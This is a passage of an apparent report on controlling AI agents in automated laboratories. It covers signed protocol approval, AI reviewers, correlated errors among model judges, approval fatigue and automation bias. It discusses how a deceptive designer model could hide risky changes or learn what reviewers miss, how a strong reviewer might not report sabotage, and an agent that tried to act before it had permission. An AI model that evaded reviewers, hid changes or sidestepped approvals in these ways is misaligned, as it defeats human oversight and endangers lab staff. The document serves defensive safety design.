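Existing designs use cryptography mainly to protect records. PUDA can compute a SHA-256 fingerprint of a project's recorded data, and the fingerprint changes if anyone alters a protocol, run or measurement. *Safe-SDL* proposes signed logs. These measures help investigators reconstruct what happened, but neither design requires the protocol to match a signed version before the equipment can start.

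### Sorting the changes

Few experiments go exactly to plan, so a laboratory needs an easy way to change an approved protocol. Each change request should list the altered fields, their old and new values, and the reason for each change. Without this list, an approver might have to reread the entries for all 384 wells to find one difference, and would probably soon stop checking.

The list of changes should show what changes in the wells as well as in the code. GPT-5's unit error at Ginkgo, dividing by a million instead of a thousand, would look like three extra zeros in a list of code changes, but a list of what each well receives would show almost every ingredient disappearing. Each new version should also be compared with the one the approver signed, because ten successive increases of 2 °C may each look trivial but together raise the temperature by 20 °C.

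The following scheme sorts changes by what they could affect. It is a suggestion, not an established standard.

| Type of change | Examples | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed within limits | Choosing the next well; changing the order of measurements; repeating a failed measurement while the budget lasts | The executor runs it and logs it |
| Needs review | Moving the controls; changing the pipetting height; using a new batch of reagent; revising the analysis | A reviewer examines it, and it runs under the existing approval if the reviewer finds no problem |
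| Needs new approval | Adding a material; exceeding a temperature, volume or budget; replacing a driver; changing the goal, the limits or the roles | An approver signs the new version before it takes effect |

Certain changes can go ahead after review alone, but only because the approver agreed to this in the original sign-off, provided the reviewer found nothing wrong. If the reviewer reports a problem, the approver has to decide.

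Some changes that look harmless still need review. Raising the pipette tips by 1.5 mm endangers nobody, but in the VERID test that change, together with better mixing, altered the results substantially. Pooling the data from before and after would combine two different experiments.

Software should classify each change using the list of differences, because designers who label their own changes will be tempted to pick the label with the quickest approval route. Any change the software can't classify should go to an approver. Stopping an experiment should never need approval, but the laboratory should record the stop as a deviation.

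### The Toronto campaign

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, University of Toronto, November 2026) shows how an approval with limits can work and how people can get round it. The researchers connected an AI agent to a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry (LC-MS) instrument, which separates the components of a mixture and measures the masses of their molecules, to find the best way to turn a simple chemical, p-toluidine, into an orange dye. The agent proposed a 28-well experiment comparing six oxidant systems at four strengths each, with four controls, and chemists reviewed it. People prepared the plate by hand, so the agent controlled only the measurements and their interpretation.

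The researcher described what the campaign needed, and the agent drafted the limits: the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the permitted wells, the maximum number of injections (each is one measurement of one sample) and the injection volume. The researcher approved these limits once and separately switched on the agent's permission to run the instrument. After that, the agent could choose and submit measurements without asking each time. It could not approve a campaign, exceed the limits, delete records or alter the history of its actions.

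Each request had to pass four layers of checks:

- **The agent's software** checked the emergency stop, the permission to run, the campaign limits and the instrument method.
- **The laboratory server** checked that the sample existed and belonged to the researcher's project, then created a record of the planned measurement.
- **The instrument's computer** checked that the instrument was free, that the method was on the approved list and that the queue had room.
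- **A final check** read the instrument's status straight after submission, to catch runs that had failed to start.

The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign. The software refused or deferred 12 of them, all in the first 52 minutes.

| Reason for refusal | Number | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher had not yet switched on permission to run | 1 | Agent's software |
| A campaign already existed for the experiment | 2 | Agent's software |
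| The agent had repeated an identical request | 3 | Agent's software |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Agent's software |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Instrument's computer |
| The queue was full | 1 | Instrument's computer |

Most of these refusals helped coordinate operations, which is useful but has little to do with who may authorise what. Three concerned authority. The agent tried once to inject a sample before it had permission, and twice to start a campaign that already existed, which would have put a second set of limits on the same experiment. After the first of these refusals, it asked the researcher to enable the run.

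The agent never tried to use an unapproved method or exceed the injection limit, so the campaign did not test how those checks respond to a violation. Nobody used the emergency stop either. Liu and colleagues describe the checks as "operational rather than chemical", meaning that the checks control what reaches the instrument but do not assess whether the experiment is hazardous. They suggest adding a separate assessment of chemical hazards before the researcher approves the limits.

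About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record, bypassing the approval step. The software then treated 30 as the limit.

This caused no harm. The same researcher had approved the original limit and could presumably have approved a higher one, and the campaign used 20 injections, so it never exceeded the old limit. The researcher later asked to requeue two failed wells, which would have taken the total above 20, but the agent resubmitted one and the instrument, which was in use, rejected it.

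The bypass is still a serious weakness. The software evidently accepted the new number without a new approval, so anyone else with write access to the record could perhaps have changed it too. The weakness would be much more serious if the number were a temperature or a quantity of a toxic material, or if a model had access to the record.

After the change, the agent could still choose the order of the measurements and which ones to repeat, but it no longer had to decide which wells were worth measuring. To test whether it could make that decision, the team later replayed the recorded data in 23 simulated campaigns with different injection limits. With tight limits, the agent usually reached the best well at about its seventh injection. In the one replay with a limit of 28, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and reached the best one at its 21st. One replay is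 weak evidence, but a higher limit may change how an agent searches as well as how long it can continue.

The limit did not cover all of the agent's measurements either. Before the campaign was in place, the agent had submitted 11 single injections by a separate route, which did not count toward the limit. This brought its total to 31, more than either limit. The system's rules allowed this, but an approver who agrees to "20 injections" should know whether that number includes test runs.

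The main lesson is that laboratories should build a way to amend approvals before anyone needs one. In Toronto, the approval screen could have reappeared with one line showing the change from 20 to 30 and the reason, for the researcher to accept or reject. The executor should also refuse any limits that do not match a signed version, so that editing the record directly has no effect. Both measures are necessary because people in a hurry will edit the record directly if they can, and will look for another workaround if the laboratory blocks direct edits without offering a way to amend the approval.

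### Good Laboratory Practice

Laboratories that test the safety of drugs and chemicals have had formal rules for protocol amendments for decades. Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) is a quality system for non-clinical safety studies, such as animal tests, whose results go to regulators. The main international text is the OECD's *Principles of Good Laboratory Practice*, revised in 1997. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own version in Part 58 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It first issued these rules in 1978, after inspectors found careless and fabricated safety studies. The FDA rules do not cover basic exploratory research, so work like the Toronto and Ginkgo campaigns would normally fall outside them.

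The OECD text defines an amendment as an intended change to the study plan after the study has begun, and a deviation as an unintended departure from the plan. The study director, the one person with overall responsibility for the study, must justify each amendment, approve it with a dated signature and keep it with the plan. The director or another responsible scientist must describe, explain and promptly acknowledge each deviation, and keep the account with the raw data. The FDA similarly requires the study director to sign and date every change to an approved protocol and the reasons for it.

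Under these rules, the higher injection limit in Toronto would have been a signed amendment with a stated reason. The overlong incubations at Ginkgo and the failed sample transfers would have been deviations, and the explanation for the incubations would have been with the raw data from the start.

GLP also requires an independent check. Under the FDA's rules, a quality assurance unit must be "entirely separate from and independent of" the people who direct and conduct the study. The unit keeps copies of the protocols, inspects the work at intervals, checks that any departures from the protocol were authorised and recorded, and compares the final report with the raw data. The OECD text also bars quality assurance staff from taking part in the studies they check. Their main job is to check compliance, so a study can pass their checks even if its research question is poor.

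Separate FDA rules on electronic records and signatures, in Part 11 of the same Title, require each signature to be linked to its record so that nobody can use ordinary means to transfer it and falsify another record. A signed fingerprint is one way to create this link. The rules also require time-stamped logs of changes, and changes must not hide earlier entries.

An adaptive campaign could probably fit this system if the study plan set limits on what the agent may decide. Choosing the next well would then count as following the plan, and only a change to those limits would need an amendment. But GLP relies heavily on people to follow the procedure and on inspectors to notice when they don't. A quality assurance inspector might find an unsigned change weeks after the experiment, whereas an executor that checks the signature can block the experiment before it starts.

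## Review of protocols by a second AI model

Fixed rules cannot judge whether a protocol makes sense, and no person can closely read every protocol in a campaign with thousands of recipes. A second AI model can read every change before it reaches the approver. If the model reviews poorly or dishonestly, the damage is limited because it can miss faults or raise false alarms but cannot release a protocol.

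### The reviewer's job

Suppose a designer wants to move a plate's controls to the outermost column, to make room for more recipes in the middle. The fixed rules find nothing wrong, since the volumes and the number of controls are correct. A review could then go as follows:

1. Software sends the reviewer the campaign's goal, the approved protocol, the new version and a list of the differences. It adds the stock records, with the batch and age of each reagent, and hazard data for the materials.
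2. The software holds back the designer's reasons for the change and any other reviewer's verdict.
3. The reviewer answers a fixed set of questions and records a first verdict.
4. The software reveals the designer's reasons. The reviewer can add a second verdict, but the first stays on record.
5. If the reviewer flags a problem, the designer either corrects the protocol, which creates a new version for review, or answers the objection. If they still disagree, the approver decides.

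The questions should cover what fixed rules cannot judge:

- Does the new version still serve the goal?
- Do the amounts, units and totals make sense together?
- Does each step have what it needs from the steps before it?
- Would the controls still reveal a failure?
- Could these materials be dangerous together, in these amounts?
- Does the work match its stated purpose?
- What could go wrong physically, such as evaporation, foaming or settling?

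A good reviewer would flag, for example, controls placed at the edge of the plate, because wells there lose more liquid to evaporation. Each flag should name the step, the problem and the evidence. The reviewer also needs to be able to answer "cannot tell", or it will guess when information is missing.

The reviewer sees the designer's reasons late because they can bias its judgment. A reviewer that first reads "the controls are robust, so the edge wells suit them" may judge the argument instead of the plate. A designer that meant to deceive would also try hardest to make that sentence persuasive. But some good changes look odd without an explanation, so the reviewer sees the reasons before the designer has to respond. This order is based on reasoning rather than on any test of protocol review.

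The number of review rounds needs a limit. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repairs written protocols and turns them into instructions for machines and people. It checks each repair against the original, so that fixing one fault does not disturb the rest, and marks the protocol as unresolved after 12 failed attempts. Each resubmission gives a flawed protocol another chance to pass. If a reviewer randomly misses a certain flaw 10% of the time, a protocol with that flaw has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five submissions. A flag should therefore stay open until somebody explicitly closes it.

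### Self-checks in AutoLabs

AutoLabs provides some of the most detailed measurements of models checking laboratory protocols, although the checking models are part of the same system that writes the protocols. A scientist describes an experiment in ordinary language, a group of AI agents works out the steps, and software converts them into a file for a liquid-handling robot. According to PNNL (2026), the robot allows 5 to 10 times as many experiments as is practical by hand. The paper appeared in *Scientific Reports* on 25 June 2026, and the detailed figures below come from the September 2025 preprint.

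The researchers compared 20 configurations, running each ten times on five experiments of increasing difficulty. The configurations varied in whether one agent or several did the work, how many agents used a reasoning model, and whether they had calculation tools and self-checks. The researchers wrote a correct procedure for each experiment and scored the output against it in two ways. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when steps are missing or unnecessary. The other score measures the typical error in the amount of each chemical in each vial, as a fraction of the range of correct amounts.

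Self-checks were either guided or unguided. In guided checks, a model went through seven checks one at a time, covering the number of steps, units, delays, plate layout, solvents, transfers and the format of each addition. In unguided checks, a model received the instructions, the whole conversation and the finished steps, and looked for any mistakes, repeating the process up to five times.

Guided checks improved the steps more than unguided checks did, but the reverse was true for the amounts. *AutoLabs* reports that unguided checks cut the error in amounts by 37% for a single agent without reasoning and by more than 50% for the other set-ups. However, the unguided checks always used a reasoning model, o3-mini, even when the agents that wrote the protocol used the non-reasoning GPT-4o. Switching the agents themselves to the reasoning model cut the error by 75% or more, so some of the benefit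 credited to unguided checking probably came from using a better model.

The non-reasoning models' worst mistakes were conceptual. In one experiment, they were supposed to add ethylene carbonate as a 1% solution, but they calculated the amounts as if it were pure. Checking the units would not reveal this mistake, because microlitres are the right unit either way.

The process also added unnecessary steps, mainly by splitting one addition of water into several. The preprint links these steps to the set-ups in which every agent used a reasoning model, and to one set-up with guided checks. R&D World, describing the published paper, links them to unguided checks. The extra steps made the protocol longer but not chemically wrong, and the models added them despite instructions not to.

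An expert engineer who worked with AutoLabs improved the results but still overlooked some errors, including missing stirring commands, caps assigned to the wrong plate and a needless delay that ruined a timed experiment. The seven guided checks would probably have missed these too, because none covers stirring speed or caps, and the check on delays looks for ones that are too short. Errors outside a checklist are easily missed, which is a good reason to add an open question at the end and a new item after every failure.

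AutoLabs provides only limited evidence for using a separate reviewer. Its checker rewrites the steps itself, so it acts as a second designer whose changes also need review. The unguided version of the checker also reads the whole conversation, including the designer's reasoning. The study covered one laboratory and one type of robot, and the robot fully carried out only two of the five experiments. Both models were well behind the best available by the time the paper came out.

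### How well current models find errors

Newer tests use better models and many more protocols. For LabCompiler, Li and colleagues took sound biology protocols and planted one error in each, making 500 flawed protocols for each of four types of error. They asked models to name the type of error and fix the protocol. The table gives the percentage of protocols for which each system named the right type.

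| Type of error | Example | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | LabCompiler with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | No step to stop the reaction before washing the cells | 79.6 | 78.4 | 93.8 |
| Wrong value or reagent | Incubate at 4 °C instead of 37 °C | 72.6 | 79.4 | 85.6 |
| Steps that disagree | Samples prepared for one number, reagents for another | 48.4 | 54.4 | 66.8 |
| Vague instruction | "An appropriate amount" of buffer | 48.2 | 47.4 | 64.2 |

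The models did worst on vague instructions and on steps that contradict each other. Missed contradictions matter a great deal when reviewing amendments, because changing an early step often causes problems in a later one. The models were much better at finding errors than at fixing them. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised about 80% of the missing steps, but its repairs scored only 39 out of 100. This is another reason for a reviewer to report problems and leave the corrections to the designer.

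LabCompiler's own results suggest that a good procedure can make up for a weaker model. LabCompiler runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which averaged 50.8% across the four types when asked directly. Its cycle of diagnosis, repair and checking raised this to 66.9%, slightly above Claude Opus 5. Adding notes drawn from 400 worked examples raised it to 77.6%. A laboratory could build similar notes from its own failures.

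Every protocol in that test contained an error, so its scores don't measure false alarms. *BioPRM* (Shao, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,649 short biology protocols. About half were sound, and the rest contained errors that the researchers had constructed with the help of language models.

| Model | Faulty protocols caught | Sound protocols wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76% | 50% |
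| GPT-6-luna | 75% | 43% |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 51% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without special training | 9% | 5% |
| BioPRM, built on Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 9% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6-luna caught about three-quarters of the faulty protocols but also flagged nearly half of the sound ones. Neither is its developer's strongest model, and a different prompt might have led them to flag fewer sound protocols. BioPRM is built on a small model from 2024, but it did better than both because Shao and colleagues trained it on thousands of protocols with the same kind of errors as those in the test. The test therefore favored BioPRM, and the researchers say they have yet to try natural errors and longer procedures. BioPRM was worst at detecting steps that relied on something no earlier step had provided, catching only 49% of those errors.

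Real changes to protocols are harder to judge than constructed errors. For *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compared published protocols with versions that scientists had adapted for their own experiments, and turned the differences into 149 questions, about a quarter of which asked for an audit of a plan. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available marks, and eight other models earned between 34.1% and 47.1%. The models were better at drawing conclusions from evidence than at answering questions that depended on practical experience. The researchers chose difficult questions and did not test human experts on them, so it is unclear how a good scientist would have scored.

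An earlier OpenAI test did compare models with human experts. Scientists wrote out 52 protocols that they had used themselves, introduced realistic mistakes and described the failed results. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model scored below 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among the 12 experts tested. Stronger models have come out since, so the ranking may have changed. The low expert score still suggests that many of these mistakes are hard for anyone to diagnose from a written description.

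Recognising a hazard is a separate skill from finding an error. *LabSafety Bench* (2024) tests hazard recognition with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios in which a model must identify dangers and respond to them. All 19 models tested made mistakes, and they adapted poorly to complex situations. These 2024 results are a poor guide to the best current models, but they suggest that a laboratory should measure hazard recognition separately instead of inferring it from a good score on protocol errors.

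A model that works through text and code may also look for a fault in the wrong place. Researchers at the biotechnology company Genentech used Claude to help automate a standard test of protein concentration with a liquid handler, a robotic arm and a plate reader. Some samples foamed and caused errors. Anthropic reports that the researchers had to guide Claude to recognise these as physical failures that needed a physical remedy, not software bugs. Without that guidance, a model might rewrite working code, and a reviewer that saw only the code and the error messages might well approve the rewrite. Reviewers should have images and sensor readings where possible, and should ask about physical causes before accepting a software fix.

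### Which model should review

A laboratory has four main choices of reviewer.

| Reviewer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The designer, in the same conversation | Cheap, and has all the context | Starts from the same assumptions and reasoning |
| A fresh instance of the same model | Free of the earlier conversation | Has the same training and blind spots |
| A different developer's model | Likely to share fewer errors | May still share many, and may be no more trustworthy |
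| A weaker trusted model | Less likely to deceive | Understands less |

Self-review is worth having because it catches slips with little extra effort, but it should not count as an independent check. A fresh instance is better, partly because it is less likely to have lost track of its original instructions. Gihan Panapitiya, who led the AutoLabs work, told R&D World that this tends to happen as a conversation grows longer.

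*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs agreed on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same developer agreed slightly more often. Accuracy had a larger effect, with more accurate models sharing more of their errors even when they came from different developers. A laboratory that picks the best model from each of two companies may therefore get less independence than it expects.

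Several later studies measure something much closer to r, the correlation between two checkers' misses, than agreement on the same wrong answer. They use models as "judges" that label or compare pieces of text, and record whether each judge is right or wrong on each item. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, the average correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. If two reviewers each missed 10% of problems, both would miss 5.8% at the first correlation and 4.1% at the second, compared with 1% if their misses were independent. Using a different family helps, but the two reviewers would still both miss about four times as many problems as independent reviewers would.

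Adding more reviewers does not solve this. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as this number of independent judges:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.36 even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

| Study | Judges | Average correlation | Worth this many independent judges |
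|---|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | about 0.2 | 3.5 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that changing the model family, the prompt style or the random starting point for training did not eliminate the shared errors. Neither study involved laboratory protocols, where the correlations could be higher or lower, but the results make it hard to defend assuming that models' errors are independent without measuring them.

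The fourth choice, a weaker trusted model, is meant to guard against deception more than mistakes. A trusted model is one that its operators judge unlikely to deceive them, often because it is less capable or more thoroughly tested. A strong model might notice that another model's protocol was sabotaged and not report it. A weaker model is less able to plan such a deception, but it is also less likely to notice the sabotage. No choice of reviewer removes this conflict, because the weaker model's limited capability is part of the reason to trust it.

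A weak reviewer would presumably also raise false alarms, objecting to a stronger designer's good ideas because it did not understand them. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models' answers, each judge underrated models that were more accurate than itself, because it marked right answers as mistakes when its own answer was wrong.

Narrower questions can ease the conflict. Llama-3.1-8B caught only 9% of faulty protocols, while the specially trained BioPRM version caught 80%, so a small model can be useful for a task it has been trained to do. But errors invented for training are not sabotage, and a narrowly trained reviewer is likely to do poorly on anything unlike its training examples. Sabotage is hard to detect even for capable reviewers. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, human auditors did little better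 than chance at telling sabotaged research records from honest ones, and the weaker AI models did no better than the humans.

It is probably best to have a strong model from another developer review the open questions and a small trusted model check a narrow list, with a flag from either enough to hold up the change. If the strong model deliberately doesn't report a problem, the trusted one might still find it. Using both means more false alarms, since each reviewer adds its own.

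### When harmful changes are rare

False alarms are a bigger problem in a working laboratory than the tests suggest, because most changes proposed in practice are harmless. Suppose designers propose 10,000 changes, 10 of which would cause real harm, and a reviewer catches 90% of the harmful changes and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would raise 9 correct flags and about 200 false ones. Although this reviewer is very accurate by ordinary standards, somebody would have to look through about 23 flags for each real problem, and people who see mostly false alarms tend to stop reading them carefully.

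The same calculation with the rates from the BioPRM test gives much worse results.

| Reviewer | Harmful changes caught, out of 10 | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 9.0 | 200 | 4.3% |
| BioPRM | 8.0 | 936 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 5.1 | 951 | 0.5% |
| GPT-6-luna | 7.5 | 4,272 | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.6 | 4,995 | 0.2% |

In the BioPRM test, 89% of BioPRM's flags were correct. The share falls below 1% here only because harmful changes are one in a thousand instead of about one in two. These figures are rough, since the rates come from short protocols with constructed errors. Some of the "false" flags would point to harmless mistakes that are still worth fixing.

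False flags are more likely in long protocols. BioPRM wrongly flagged only 1.6% of sound steps when it judged steps individually. If those errors were independent, a faultless protocol of 100 steps would have an 80% chance of at least one false flag. A reviewing model makes fewer judgements if it reviews the list of differences and uses the rest of the protocol as background.

Reducing false alarms makes flags far more believable than catching the last few harmful changes does. In the example, raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% adds one correct flag, but still fewer than 5% of flags would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% leaves about 20 false flags, so nearly a third of flags would be correct.

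One way to do this is to send only the flagged changes to a second reviewer. If the second reviewer confirms 90% of the real problems and 10% of the false ones, the approver sees about 28 flags, of which 8 are real. On average, the second reviewer dismisses about one of the nine real problems. This trade-off is reasonable for changes that could waste a plate but poor for changes that could injure somebody, so flags about physical danger should go straight to the approver. The trade-off is also worse if both reviewers tend to raise the same false alarms.

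### Testing a reviewer with planted errors

These calculations require knowing how often the reviewer misses a problem and how often it raises a false alarm. A laboratory cannot measure either rate reliably from ordinary operation, because nobody learns about missed problems that never cause visible trouble. It can measure them by planting errors in the protocols it submits for review.

To test the reviewer, staff take protocols that ran well, introduce one known error into some of them, leave the others unchanged and mix them all into the normal queue. Nothing should indicate to the reviewer which protocols are tests. The share of planted errors that it flags is its catch rate, and the share of unchanged protocols that it flags is its false-alarm rate. The LabCompiler test is a useful example to follow. It used four defined types of error, software confirmed that each protocol contained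 only one error, and biologists checked a fifth of the errors of each type to make sure they were real defects.

Test protocols must never reach the machines. The fingerprint check described earlier blocks them as long as nobody signs them. A separate person should keep the list of planted errors where neither the designer nor the reviewer can access it.

Small tests give only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. A reviewer that catches 9 out of 10 planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 60% to 98%. Catching 90 out of 100 narrows the range to about 83% to 94%. A reviewer that catches all 30 errors in a test could still miss nearly one in ten in the long run. The laboratory should also score each type of error separately, since a reviewer that averages 80% could be finding nearly every wrong temperature but only half of the steps that contradict each other.

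A laboratory can also use planted errors to measure how much two reviewers' misses overlap. Suppose both reviewers see the same 200 planted errors and each misses 20. If their misses were independent, they would miss about two errors in common. If they miss nine in common, the correlation r is about 0.39, and the second reviewer adds much less than its own score suggests. This test takes little extra work and lets the laboratory estimate the correlation from its own protocols instead of guessing from shopping labels.

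The choice of errors matters as much as the number. If the reviewer's own model invents them, it will tend to choose errors that it can recognise. The laboratory's past failures are a better source. For example, the Ginkgo campaign would have supplied an overfilled well and a unit error on the first day. Natural mistakes may also be harder to recognise than planted ones. Li and colleagues tested LabCompiler on 259 protocols containing errors that student teams had made in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. On its own, DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the type of error in 43.6% of these protocols, compared with 50.8% of those with planted errors.

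Catching planted errors is no evidence that a reviewer would catch sabotage, because staff plant typical errors, which a saboteur would avoid. A designer that sees every verdict can gradually learn what the reviewer misses, so the laboratory should tell the designer what to fix but withhold the reviewer's scores.

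## Sign-off by one person

A reviewer can only report problems, so a person still has to decide whether a protocol runs. Requiring that person's signature can add expert judgement, because the approver may notice something that the software and the reviewer missed. The approver can also stop a run by not signing, because the equipment will not start without the signature. The signature can also establish responsibility by showing who released which version.

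A signature can do one of these jobs without the others. An approver who signs without reading adds no judgement but is still responsible. An approver who reads carefully and refuses has stopped nothing if the executor runs the protocol anyway. Stopping an action is mostly a technical problem, which the signed fingerprint described earlier solves. Fixing responsibility only takes a name and a date. Judgement takes the most effort, and a laboratory can easily have the other two and believe it has all three.

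### What the approver needs

To add judgement, an approver has to know what the experiment is for, because a safe change can still defeat its purpose. The approver also needs the list of differences from the last signed version, the worst credible outcome and the reviewer's objections. The outcome has to be credible because a list of every conceivable accident helps the approver about as little as no list at all.

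Enough time to review and real power to refuse are harder to provide. Ten minutes may be enough to consider one changed volume but not a new material. A junior scientist whose supervisor wants the experiment, or a manager whose bonus depends on finishing the campaign, may have only a formal power to refuse. Silence should count as a refusal, because if a run starts unless somebody objects, an approver who is ill has in effect approved it.

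Suppose the goal of a campaign is to find a cheaper protective coating. The designer has been making 5 ml batches and now proposes making 50 ml, to have enough for a strength test. Mixing the ingredients releases heat. A batch ten times larger, in a vessel of the same shape, has less than half as much surface per millilitre, so it loses heat more slowly. The table shows two ways to request approval for this change.

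| | Poor request | Good request |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Scale-up for downstream testing | Make 40 ml of the best coating so far, for one strength test |
| Change | Version 14 replaces version 13 | Since version 11, the last one signed: batch from 5 ml to 50 ml, vessel from 10 ml to 100 ml, nothing else |
| Worst credible outcome | Low risk; all automatic checks passed | The mixture overheats and boils over, and someone has to clean up hot solvent |
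| Reviewer's objection | One comment, addressed | Still open: the 5 ml batches warmed by 12 °C, and nobody has measured a larger one |
| Alternative | None given | Make eight 5 ml batches and pool them, which takes three hours longer |
| Reply | Runs at 14:00 unless you object | Does not run without your signature; you can approve one run, refuse or ask a question |

Nearly every line of the poor request could be true. The checks did pass, and the designer did respond to the comment, though only to disagree with it. An approver who opened the files might find the heat problem, but nothing in the request would lead them to look for it. With the good request, many approvers would probably choose the eight small batches.

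Who writes the request also matters. A designer that assumes the larger batch will warm by only 12 °C will honestly describe the risk as low. A designer that meant to deceive could write the same description, or hide the one important request among dozens of trivial ones. Software should therefore fill in the list of changes, and the reviewer should describe the worst outcome and add its own objections. The designer can supply the purpose and suggest alternatives.

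### Approval fatigue

Some of the most detailed figures on how people approve an AI's actions come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and a later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives a figure of 97%. Anthropic describes a problem it calls "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

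A high approval rate does not prove that approvers are careless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect approver will approve 99.9% of them. Finding out whether approvers are paying attention requires giving them something they should refuse.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse to approve a dangerous command. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

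Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it let through. A person who approves prompts in this way therefore adds very little protection behind a good automatic check. Anthropic published the study in a post promoting that check as a replacement for the prompts, so it had an interest in the result, but the gap is large.

The 13.6% figure is probably too pessimistic for protocols. The testers worked in a practice environment where a mistake had no consequences for them, whereas a scientist may have to work beside the equipment. Protocols also arrive less often than commands. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. This shows that people who approve commands almost automatically can be much more critical of a larger request, although the 39% does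 not measure how well they spot danger, because some presumably just wanted a different plan. A protocol is more like a plan, unless the laboratory asks for approval of every step.

### Rare problems

Even a rested approver may miss a problem because problems are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

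Later work has confirmed the effect many times. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They measured sensitivity, which is how well people can tell a target from its surroundings, separately from the criterion, which is how much evidence people want before they report a target. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer that nothing was there, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, did not differ reliably from novices. Effects tended to be larger in the smaller studies, so the average may be somewhat too high.

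People miss extremely rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. In the earlier example of a working laboratory, 0.1% of proposed changes were harmful, which is below that 0.15% threshold.

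These percentages do not apply directly to protocol review. Someone searching a picture knows what the target looks like and usually decides within seconds, while an approver may read for several minutes without knowing what the fault looks like. These differences could make detection better or worse. The shift in criterion seems more likely to apply, because it comes from expecting to find nothing, and an approver whose last 200 protocols were fine has the same reason to expect no fault in the next one.

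Boredom may also play a part. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. Their paper's title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributes most misses of the rarer targets to wandering attention. If the same is true of approvers, telling them to be more careful is unlikely to help for long.

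### Trusting the AI's answer

In most laboratories of this kind, the approver will also see an AI reviewer's verdict. People tend to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. This is known as automation bias, and some of the clearest experiments on it come from medical imaging.

The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

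| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Great | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. The review warns against applying these figures directly to medical practice, partly because the AI system was simulated.

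Experts fared better in a second experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which misleadingly pointed to harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans with misleading markings as unremarkable when they read them without AI, but only 23% when they saw the markings. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each group made only 30 such readings, so this is weak evidence that experts are immune.

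People may follow incorrect AI advice even when told that the system is unreliable, as clinicians did in work on chest X-rays described in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*.

The task in these studies is fairly close to protocol approval, since in both a trained person checks a machine's technical judgement. An approver who reads "no problems found" may well stop looking for problems. The aneurysm study suggests that an approver could also accept a false alarm and refuse a good experiment. But choosing a category for an image is a narrower task than judging a protocol, and an approver can ask the reviewer for its evidence, so the size of the bias in a laboratory remains uncertain.

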